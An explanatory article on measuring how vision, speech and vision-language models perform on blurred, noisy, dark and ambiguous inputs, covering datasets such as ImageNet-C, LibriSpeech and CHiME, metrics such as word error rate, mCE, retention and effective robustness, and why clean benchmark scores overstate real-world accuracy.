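# Testing vision and audio models on degraded, ambiguous and low-light inputs

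## What are clean, degraded, ambiguous and low-light inputs?

Vision models take images as input, and audio models take sound. Developers usually test these models on a fixed set of sharp, well-lit pictures or clear recordings and count the errors. In everyday use, the same models also receive blurred photographs, dark video frames and speech with a coffee machine running in the background. Testing on poor inputs means measuring how often a model is still right when the picture or sound is bad, and what it does when the input no longer contains the answer.

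At noon, a camera in a passing car photographs a speed-limit sign that reads 60, and the digits come out crisp and black on white. When the car passes the sign again late at night, the headlights glare off its face, the car's movement blurs the digits, and the areas outside the beam are grainy. The correct answer is still 60. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) presents about 6,000 night-time images of signs on Indian roads and lists glare, motion blur, sensor noise and underexposure as problems at night. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes, similarly pairs images of the same scene, one taken in clear daytime weather and the other at night or in fog, rain or snow.

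For the CHiME-3 speech-recognition contest, people read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to a tablet computer, first in a sound-isolated booth and then in cafés, on buses, beside busy roads and in pedestrian areas (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016, *The Third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*). In the cafés, the microphones also picked up the babble of other customers, music, kitchen noise and espresso machines.

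### Models and test scores

Some models do one narrow job. An image classifier gives each picture a label from a fixed list, and a speech recogniser turns speech into text. A vision-language model is more general. It takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can upload the photograph of the sign and ask what the speed limit is. An audio language model takes sound and text and answers in text or speech, so a user can play the café recording and ask what the second speaker ordered.

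To score any of these, a tester needs a test set, a collection of inputs that people have already labeled with the right answers. The tester runs the model on every input and reports its accuracy, the share of outputs that match those answers. If a model reads 920 of 1,000 sign photographs correctly, its accuracy is 92%. This is also an estimate of how likely the model is to read a new photograph correctly, as long as that photograph resembles the ones in the test set.

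A clean input is an image or recording in which the content needed for the task is easy to see or hear, so whether an input is clean depends on the task. The night photograph is a poor input for reading the digits but a good one for telling whether the street lamps are on.

### Degraded, ambiguous and low-light inputs

A degraded input has lost information, so scenes that would have given clearly different clean images now give almost the same one. With enough blur, for example, a 60 and an 80 become the same grey blob. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe everyday causes such as an out-of-focus lens, quick camera movement, ice crystals on the glass, visible pixels in an enlarged low-resolution picture, and JPEG compression artefacts. Sound degrades in similar ways, through wind, a distant microphone,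 loud peaks that the recorder cuts off, or a signal that drops out for a moment. Robustness researchers use "corruption" to mean a defined alteration of this sort that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Images and speech each carry the same information several times over, so they can often lose a good deal of it before the answer is lost too. A blurred stop sign, for example, is still red and still has eight sides. Past some point, though, nobody could get the answer from the input, and the stored answer is right only because somebody knows it from elsewhere. People who build datasets have to decide where that point lies. Mishra and Lone discarded frames in which glare or blur left no discernible sign, and they gave the label "unknown" to signs that were visible but that nobody could assign to a class.

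Ambiguity is a different problem. An ambiguous input supports several answers even when it is perfectly sharp. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, studied visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image, and sorted the reasons why people disagree on the answer. Three of their nine reasons bear on input quality:

- The image is of low quality: too small, out of focus, or with nothing visible in it.
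- The image is good, but the answer is not in it, so some of the answers are guesses. A blind user who asks whether the milk has expired may have photographed the side of the carton without the date.
- The image is good and the question is valid, but together they have more than one valid reading. Asked where the baby elephants are in a picture, people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad".

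Only the last of these is actually ambiguous. The milk carton is a case of missing evidence, and a model can't find the date by working out what the user meant. An earlier paper, *Visual Question* (2016), also distinguishes ambiguous questions from ambiguous visual content. "Where are the elephants?" is loosely worded, and a better question would fix the problem. Rephrasing doesn't help when a distant figure in a shop window could be either a person or a mannequin.

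These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that a user should retake a picture that is poor or leaves out the answer, but should change the question if the question is the problem. A sharper lens would not resolve the elephant example. Similarly, even a flawless recording of a caller saying her first name cannot show whether she spells it Ann or Anne.

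A low-light input is a degraded input with a particular physical cause. Too few photons reached the sensor, and the image is therefore both dim and noisy. The dimness is the easier half to understand. For the noise, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, start from a simple equation for the raw number that a camera stores at each pixel:

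D = K·I + N

I is the number of electrons that the incoming light frees in the pixel, which is proportional to the brightness of the scene. K is the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal. N is the sum of all the noise.

One part of N comes from light itself. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures of the same white wall give slightly different counts. This variation is called photon shot noise. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the typical fluctuation is the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average fluctuates by about 100, or 1%. At 100 electrons the fluctuation is 10, or 10%, and at 4 electrons it is 2, or 50%. Wei and colleagues note that even a perfect sensor could not avoid this noise.

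The camera's electronics add more noise. Read noise, which arises when the circuit turns electrons into a voltage, is present even with the lens cap on. If it amounts to five electrons per pixel, it is negligible next to a signal of 10,000 but larger than a signal of 4. Wei and colleagues also model faint horizontal stripes, which come from the way the circuit reads out rows, and the rounding error from storing a voltage as a whole number.

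Brightening the image afterwards does not help much, because it amplifies the shot noise along with the signal. A noon photograph darkened in an editing program is not a low-light input in this sense, because it was captured with plenty of photons. When Wei and colleagues simulate low light, they divide the values of a clean image by a factor between 100 and 300 and then add noise from their model, because division alone would darken the picture without adding grain.

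Each way a photographer can try to collect more light has a drawback. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and smartphone cameras do not offer it. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves. A flash reaches only nearby objects and can distort colours. So real night photographs tend to have several faults at once, as the one of the speed-limit sign did.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives later. For example, a model trained to read signs in daytime photographs faces one when it is used at night. In the most common form, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. In the sign example, more of the pictures are dark, but the correct answer for a sign showing 60 is still 60.

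An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or very rare in the model's training data. Whether a poor input is also out-of-distribution depends on that data. Developers trained older models on curated collections of fairly good photographs, such as ImageNet, so a heavily blurred picture was generally both. It may not be out-of-distribution for models that learn from huge collections of web images, where blur, noise and compression artefacts are already common, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out.

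An input can be degraded or out-of-distribution without being both. A shaky phone picture of a dog is degraded, but a web-trained model has been trained on thousands like it. A sharp daylight photograph of a road sign from a country missing from the training data is clean but out-of-distribution. To get images that would be new to web-trained models, Li and colleagues had to invent strange alterations, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, which no camera does by accident. Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on the model, so the same blurred picture of a dog can be new to one model and routine for another.

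### Measuring noise and errors in speech

Testers describe how noisy a recording is by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. They usually give it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

| SNR | Power of the speech compared with the noise |
|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 times |
| 10 dB | 10 times |
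| 3 dB | about twice |
| 0 dB | equal |
| −10 dB | one tenth |

A lower figure means a harder recording, and a negative one means that the noise is stronger than the voice. (Papers on imaging need some care, because some compute the ratio from the light level in a way that doubles the number of decibels.)

A tester who mixes a clean recording with separate noise can set the SNR exactly by adjusting the noise level. For a recording made in a real café, the tester has to estimate the SNR. Barker and colleagues did this with a second microphone on a headset, close to the talker's mouth, whose signal they treated as clean. Because SNR is an average, one second of noise from an espresso machine can mask a word even if the recording's overall SNR is high. SNR also doesn't identify the type of noise, so the steady hum of a fridge can give the same SNR as a conversation at the next table.

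For the errors themselves, the standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define it through the smallest number of single-word edits that separate the model's transcript from the correct one:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a speaker says "please bring the large red umbrella from the hall cupboard" and the model transcribes it as "please bring the large bread umbrella from hall cupboard now". The model has substituted "bread" for "red", deleted one "the" and inserted "now". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Jurafsky and Martin give a harder example from a real telephone call, where the transcript of thirteen spoken words contains six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%.

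WER can exceed 100% because the number of words spoken limits substitutions and deletions but not insertions. If the model gets all ten words of the umbrella sentence right but adds twelve words from the next table, it has made twelve errors on ten words, and its WER is 120%. Subtracting WER from 100 therefore does not give a proper accuracy, because the result can be negative.

Two conventions also affect the figure. Before counting, testers normally remove differences that do not matter, for instance by dropping "um" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same. They then count every word equally, so losing "Tuesday" from an appointment changes the figure as much as losing "a".

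### Accident and attack

Rain, darkness and chatter do not aim at anything. An attacker does. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a particular model fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice. Research papers use "robustness" for resistance to both, which causes a fair amount of confusion, and Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two with a pair of formulas. Write f for the model, x for a clean input, y for its correct answer and P for the probability over inputs from the test distribution. Ordinary accuracy is then P(f(x) = y). For accidental degradation they take an average:

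corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here c(x) is the input after corruption c, and each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the real world. For deliberate alteration they take a minimum:

adversarial robustness = minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is the change the attacker adds to the input, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size, and b is the small maximum size allowed. As written, the formula uses the same δ for every image. Attackers more often compute a separate δ for each image, which makes the accuracy the same or lower.

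Suppose 70% of the pictures reaching a sign reader are slightly blurred and it reads 90% of those correctly, 20% are noisy and it reads 80%, and 10% are foggy and it reads 50%. Its corruption robustness is the weighted average, 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 84%. Its adversarial robustness could be far lower than even the 50% for fog, because an attacker searches for the small change that does the most harm.

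The average also has a weakness, because it depends on the frequencies. If we move this sign reader to a foggy coast where the shares are 50%, 10% and 40%, the average falls to 73% even though the model hasn't changed.

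## Why does a high score on clean inputs overstate reliability?

A system's accuracy in use depends on its operating conditions, that is, the lighting, noise, devices and settings it meets and how often it meets each of them. The arithmetic is the same weighted average as for the sign reader on the foggy coast, with clean inputs now included as one of the conditions:

accuracy in use = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + wₙaₙ

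Here w₁ is the share of inputs that arrive under the first condition, a₁ is the model's accuracy on those inputs, and so on. The shares add up to 1. A developer who tests only on clean inputs measures just one of these accuracies. Quoting it as the model's overall accuracy amounts to assuming that the model is equally accurate under every other condition.

Take an invented example, a phone app that reads the labels on medicine boxes:

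| Photographs | Share of inputs | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 95% | 300 |
| Dim | 25% | 80% | 500 |
| Dark or blurred | 15% | 55% | 675 |
| All | 100% | 85.25% | 1,475 |

At the clean score of 95%, the app would make 500 errors in 10,000 photographs, but it makes almost three times as many. The dark or blurred photographs are the smallest group, but they produce the most errors. The clean score overstates accuracy by the sum of the loss under each poor condition times that condition's share of the photographs: 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 40 = 9.75 points. If poor inputs are rare, or reduce accuracy only slightly, the clean score is about right. This may well be true of a document scanner with its own lamp and a glass plate.

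A buyer who relies on the clean score can also choose the wrong product. Suppose a rival app reads 97% of the clear photographs, 70% of the dim ones and 40% of the dark or blurred ones. It scores two points higher than the first app on clean inputs, but its accuracy in use is 81.7%, so it makes 355 more errors in every 10,000 photographs.

### How test sets become clean

Test sets tend to become easy unintentionally, through a series of sensible decisions about where to get the data and what to throw away.

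The ImageNet team, for example, gathered candidate photographs through image search engines and photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. Photographers had already filtered these images, because someone who takes five pictures of a dog is unlikely to upload the blurred ones. The team then showed each candidate to several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to pick out the images that matched a given label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team included an image only if a convincing majority picked it. This rule is a good way to remove wrong labels, but it also removes some correctly labeled images that are hard to make out, because workers disagree about those too.

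In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much this choice matters. They built a new version of the ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, from new Flickr photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. For each candidate image, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked the image for its label. They then drew three test sets of 10,000 images from these candidates, removed wrong labels by hand, and ran existing classifiers on all three.

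| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average accuracy compared with the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked images for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though all the images were correctly labeled. Apart from AlexNet (2012) and a few small models tuned to match it, all the convolutional networks in the study scored within about 14 points of each other. The choice of images therefore affected accuracy as much as several years of progress in the models.

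The 11.8-point drop is the most famous and most disputed number in this table. The matched set was meant to be as easy as the original, so Recht and colleagues took the drop as a sign that classifiers fail on slightly harder images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the two sets were not matched. With only about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate, and the Flickr pool contained more confusing pictures than ImageNet did. Some confusing pictures got a high selection frequency by chance and were matched with images that really were easy. Similarly, if you flip many fair coins ten times each, a few may land heads every time and be mistaken for coins with two heads.

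When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Because most of the drop comes from the new images being harder to identify, the result supports the claim about selection and weakens the claim that classifiers mysteriously fail on near-identical data. However, selection frequency measures agreement among workers, not blur or darkness. Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, photo filters or unusual poses could make an image harder, but they did not establish which did.

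In speech recognition, "clean" usually refers to part of LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings. In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained a recogniser on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, ran it on the audiobooks and ranked the speakers by word error rate rather than by measured noise. They labelled the half with fewer errors "clean" and the other half "other". A "clean" speaker is therefore one whom an earlier recogniser transcribed more accurately, whether because of a better microphone or an accent closer to US English.

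The test-clean set contains 20 men and 20 women drawn at random from the easier half of the speakers. The test-other set deliberately uses harder speakers, but they come from the third quarter of the ranking, so the hardest quarter is in neither set. A few recordings with severe sound problems were also discarded. Everyone in both sets is reading a finished text aloud, generally without the hesitations and restarts of ordinary talk.

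Speech recognisers make far fewer errors on sentences read aloud than on conversation. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on English sentences read aloud for the FLEURS dataset and found an average word error rate of 4.1%. On recordings of English conversations, the average was 19.9%, even before the team added any distortion. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that systems that make almost no errors on standard test sets do substantially worse on everyday recordings of dialects and less-studied languages.

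Synthetic speech is a newer source of clean test audio. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) points out that most test sets for models that converse by voice use high-quality text-to-speech programs, which are cheap and give a perfect transcript but produce uniform, noise-free audio. To measure the effect on scores, Tay and colleagues took recordings of children speaking English and had a text-to-speech program produce the same sentences in a child's voice. Whisper Large V3, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of the real children.

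One remedy is to average scores over several kinds of recording. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems for short English clips by their average WER on eight test sets, which include earnings calls and European Parliament sessions. But two of the eight are the LibriSpeech sets, and only one, a collection of meetings, is entirely spontaneous speech. The average also weights the sets equally, and few users have inputs in those proportions.

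### Equal clean scores, unequal models

Poor inputs lower some models' scores much more than others', even when the models have the same clean score. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's score on poor inputs by subtracting a fixed number from its clean score.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example. It compares Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier recogniser, that had the same word error rate on test-clean.

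| Recordings | WER of wav2vec 2.0 | WER of Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| CallHome (telephone calls) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 test sets, without test-clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average on the other test sets. A buyer who saw only the first row would have judged the two models equal. The second row would not have helped much, because the "other" speakers are also reading audiobooks.

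Training data explains the difference. The wav2vec model was trained on LibriSpeech, so test-clean closely resembled its training data. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and was tested on LibriSpeech without training on it. Radford and colleagues use this distinction to explain why models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings, even though by 2021 the best WER on test-clean was 1.4%, far below the 5.8% that an earlier study had measured for people. Like Whisper, the person had not trained on LibriSpeech. The recordings in the table also differ in accent, vocabulary and style of speech, so poor sound accounts for only part of the gap.

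Models trained on identical data can score almost the same on clean images and still differ widely on degraded ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on the same images, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, the 50 copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies two standard deviations above and below that average would score about 24% and 15%, and you could not tell from their clean scores which was which. Across the 50 copies, the team found no reliable correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy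 on any of the corruptions they examined.

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors models that also handle pixelation well, so whether it produces one is a matter of chance. The size of the effect depends on the corruption. For brightness changes, the scores of 50 models trained with the same procedure had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so testing almost any one of them would have given a similar result.

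D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They produced ten versions that differed only in the random seed of the last stage of training, and tested them on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. The versions differed more from one another on these pictures than on the standard test set. The new camera set had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra spread.

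These studies are old by the standards of the field, and web-trained models now dominate, but the problem remains. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests current vision-language models on 133 image alterations of varying kind and strength. On clean pictures from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answered 88.4% correctly. Under its most damaging alteration, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3 points, while Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 under its own. Their average losses across all 133 alterations were about equal. Most alterations did little harm to either model, so the difference matters mainly to people whose images have one of the more damaging faults.

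A high score on clean inputs can hide a specific fault. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) compares a heavily compressed speech recogniser with an already released model. Their error rates differed by 0.40 percentage points on LibriSpeech test-clean and 2.26 points on FLEURS. Most of the extra gap came from volume. Many FLEURS recordings are very quiet, and both models dropped words at the beginning of clips, the compressed one more often. Turning the volume up reduced the gap to 0.97 points, which was the same as on LibriSpeech in proportion to the error rates. The clean comparison missed only the difference on quiet recordings, because test-clean did not include any.

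Clean inputs can also hide the value of a component. Some speech recognisers use video of the speaker's lips as well as sound. On an older test set of clear talks, *LRS-VoxMM* (2026) found little difference between strong systems with and without video, which might lead a developer to leave out the camera. On more varied recordings, the systems with video generally did better.

### Questions that do not need the picture

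Besides leaving out some conditions, a test can overstate accuracy on the ones it includes if the model can answer some of the questions without using the image.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 test questions about photographs can be answered from their wording or answer options alone, and that a model gets all of these right. It has to read the picture to answer the other 60 and gets half of them right, so its score is 40 + 30 = 70%. A user who asks what a sign says gives the model no such clues, so its accuracy for her is 50%. If all the pictures are darkened until the model can read only one in five, its score falls to 52%, while its accuracy for this user falls to 20%. The score still overstates accuracy after dark pictures are added to the test set, because the model can still answer 40 of the questions without reading the picture.

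The numbers above are invented, but the effect is real. Saxena and colleagues ran their models without the images to get a blind baseline, then subtracted it from the clean score to get the visual gain, the part of the score that depends on the image. Without images, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMBench fell from 88.4% to 40.2%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten answer options each, it fell from 31.5% to 24.4%, so the model kept more than three quarters of its score. Random guessing would get about 10%.

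This makes it easy to mistake a small drop for robustness. The most harmful alteration lowered the model's score by 26.3 points on MMBench but only 7.4 points on MMMU-Pro, where seeing the unaltered image had raised the score by only 7.1 points. The model lost the whole benefit of the image and still scored about 24%. A sample of 532 questions is too small to distinguish 7.1 from 7.4, but it is large enough to show that this test could hardly have revealed a failure to see.

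### Do clean scores at least rank models correctly?

Often they do, and this is the best argument for continuing to use them. Recht and colleagues ranked their ImageNet models by accuracy on the old test set and again on the new one, and very little changed. AlexNet was 64th on both lists. For the matched version of ImageNetV2, a straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

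A model that scores 80% on the old set gets about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 70% gets about 57.5%. Both old scores greatly overestimate accuracy on the new set, but the better model stays ahead, and its lead grows slightly, from 10 points to about 11.1. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the same close relation between old and new scores for 204 classifiers tested on several sets of new images.

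Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order might survive. Give each classifier one number for its skill, s, and each image one number for its difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty in a certain standard way, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

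where Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Take two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0, and set σ to 1. With an average difficulty of 0, they score about 86% and 76%. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score about 76% and 64%. A harder test set lowers everyone's accuracy, but whoever has more skill stays ahead.

They present this explanation as plausible but don't claim it is true. Its main assumption is that each model has a single skill. If reading sharp pictures and reading pixelated ones are partly separate skills, a model can be stronger in one and weaker in the other, and the order of the models can change with the mix of inputs.

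How well clean scores predict performance on corrupted images also depends on how far apart the models are. The ImageNet models in the study ranged from roughly 20% to 83%, and with differences that large, almost any sensible test will identify the better model. The 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained were all within a fraction of a point of each other on clean images, and their clean scores were useless for predicting how they would do on corrupted ones. A buyer choosing among this year's leading models, which are often a point or two apart, is closer to the second situation.

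Differences in training data can change how models rank on other inputs, even when their clean scores are far apart. The smallest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 6.7% on test-clean, more than twice that of the wav2vec model, but on other recordings it did about as well as the best models trained on LibriSpeech. When Radford and colleagues added pub noise to test-clean, many of the 14 other models beat Whisper while the noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 dB.

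Rankings can also change with the type of recording. On Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard, Cohere Labs Transcribe has a lower average WER than ElevenLabs Scribe v2 on short English clips (5.42% against 5.83%) but a higher one on recordings longer than 30 seconds (9.73% against 7.32%). This may be partly because of how each system cuts up long audio and partly because long recordings of meetings and interviews contain more hesitations.

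A clean score is a reasonable starting point for drawing up a shortlist, especially among models with similar training data. It is much less useful to a pharmacy deciding whether staff must check every label the app reads, because the pharmacy needs the error rate itself. A line like the one for ImageNetV2 could convert a clean score into a realistic one, but somebody would first have to test many models on the poor inputs to fit the line.

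## How is the drop in performance measured?

Testing a model on clean inputs and again on poor ones gives two scores, and the way they are compared can change which model looks better. Taori and colleagues describe two imaginary image classifiers. Model A scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a harder one, while model B scores 90% and 76%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard set | 80% | 90% |
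| Accuracy on the harder set | 75% | 76% |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Retention | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Errors on the harder set, compared with model A | 100% | 96% |
| Increase in errors, compared with model A | 100% | 280% |

Model B is more accurate on both sets, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants correct answers. But it loses almost three times as much accuracy as model A, and in this sense Taori and colleagues call model A more robust.

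### Drop and retention

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, in percentage points:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on corrupted inputs

The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, is easy to interpret because a drop of 14 points means 14 extra errors in every 100 inputs. Its weakness is that the possible drop depends on how far above guessing the model scores on clean inputs. On questions with ten answer options, guessing gets 10%, so a model that scores 31% on clean images can hardly drop by more than 21 points. With four options, guessing gets 25%, so a model that scores 90% can drop by 65 points.

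Retention expresses the loss as a proportion:

retention = accuracy on corrupted inputs ÷ clean accuracy

Retention, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps on degraded inputs, makes models with different clean scores easier to compare, but an inaccurate model can still have high retention. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) presents OCR-Robust, a test of questions about text, charts and diagrams in images. On the charts, tables and geometry diagrams, GPT-5.2 retained 87.6% of its clean accuracy on average. A two-step system, in which one program extracted the text and GPT-5.1 answered from that text alone, retained 98.2%. However, its clean accuracy was only 26.4%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.2. On corrupted images, its accuracy was about 26%, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.2.

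Cheng and colleagues count any retention above 100% as 100%. This prevents a chance gain under one corruption from cancelling a real loss under another. It also makes the average slightly too low, because it removes chance gains above 100% but keeps chance losses. If a corruption has no real effect and the measured retention is 98% half the time and 102% the other half, the capped average is 99% instead of 100%.

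### Errors compared with a reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich count errors instead of correct answers. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. For each type, they compare the model with AlexNet, the 2012 classifier:

Corruption Error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels

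Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The average of these ratios over the 15 types of corruption, as a percentage, is the mean Corruption Error (mCE). AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has an mCE of 76.7, so its error rate is about 23% lower than AlexNet's on average across the 15 types.

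On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, which is 45% fewer errors. ResNet-50's advantage is therefore only about half as large on corrupted images. To measure how much a model deteriorates, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rates first:

Relative Corruption Error = sum of (the model's error rate − its clean error rate) ÷ sum of (AlexNet's error rate − its clean error rate)

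Suppose AlexNet's error rate under some corruption averages 80%, and ResNet-50's is 76.7% of AlexNet's, or 61.4%. That is 36.5 points above AlexNet's clean error rate and 37.5 points above ResNet-50's. Dividing ResNet-50's increase by AlexNet's gives a Relative Corruption Error of 103%, so ResNet-50 is slightly less robust by this measure, even though it makes far fewer errors. The 80% is invented, but the real results are similar. Hendrycks and Dietterich found little or no progress on the relative measure between AlexNet and ResNet, even though mCE fell by almost a quarter.

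The two measures can rank models differently because the relative one doesn't count the errors a model makes on clean images. A classifier that gets most clean images wrong can have a low relative error because it has few correct answers that could become wrong when the images are degraded.

Both measures also depend on the reference model and the list of corruptions. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but has an mCE of 104.4. About half of the excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression, where its Corruption Error is 134. A user whose images are never heavily compressed could ignore that part. Saxena and colleagues also report mCE for vision-language models, but they use Gemma-3-12B as the reference on one set of questions and Molmo2-8B on the other, so their scores are not comparable to mCE scores on ImageNet-C.

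### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare a model with ordinary models that have the same clean accuracy. They plot the accuracy of many standard classifiers on the original test set against their accuracy on a harder one, and fit a line through the points. For a model with clean accuracy x, the line gives a predicted accuracy on the harder set, β(x). Then

effective robustness = accuracy on the harder set − β(clean accuracy)

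A model that does exactly as well as its clean score predicts has an effective robustness of zero.

They fit the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)). On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. This seems reasonable, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors. The conversion also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also reports that logits gave the best straight line.

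For models A and B, suppose the fitted line is

logit(β) = 0.9 × logit(x) − 0.6

It predicts 65.6% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 79.9% for one with 90%. Model A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +9.4 points. Model B scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −3.9 points.

High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs on sets of nearly identical video frames, scoring each classifier on the worst frame in each set. On one collection of videos, these classifiers were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that the line predicted very low accuracy on the worst frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report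 relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the harder set with the training minus the accuracy without it. A worthwhile method should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

The result also depends on how well the line fits. For ImageNetV2, the new version of the ImageNet test set, the fit is almost perfect (r² = 1.00, where 1 means every point lies on the line). For one of the video sets, r² is 0.83, so a model a point or two above the line may only reflect scatter.

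A more serious problem arises when the models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection from Flickr. The conclusion reversed when a YFCC test set replaced the ImageNet one as the clean set. A model tends to score higher on a test set that resembles its training data, which raises its predicted accuracy on the harder set and so lowers its effective robustness. The paper instead predicts accuracy from the scores on both clean sets together. This requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build if the developer keeps the data secret.

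### What the image contributed

Because part of a vision-language model's clean score may not come from the image, Saxena and colleagues also compare the drop with the visual gain, the clean accuracy minus the blind baseline:

relative corruption error = absolute drop ÷ visual gain × 100%

(Despite the similar name, this is not the Relative Corruption Error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which uses a reference model.)

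On MMBench, Gemma-3-12B scores 85.3% with clean images and 41.2% without any, so its visual gain is 44.1 points. Its most damaging corruption lowers the score by 32.1 points, to 53.2%. By retention, the model keeps 62% of its clean accuracy, but this understates the damage, because it has lost about 73% of what the image contributed (32.1 ÷ 44.1). A loss of 100% would mean the model does no better than it would without the image, and a loss above 100% would mean the corrupted image is worse than none.

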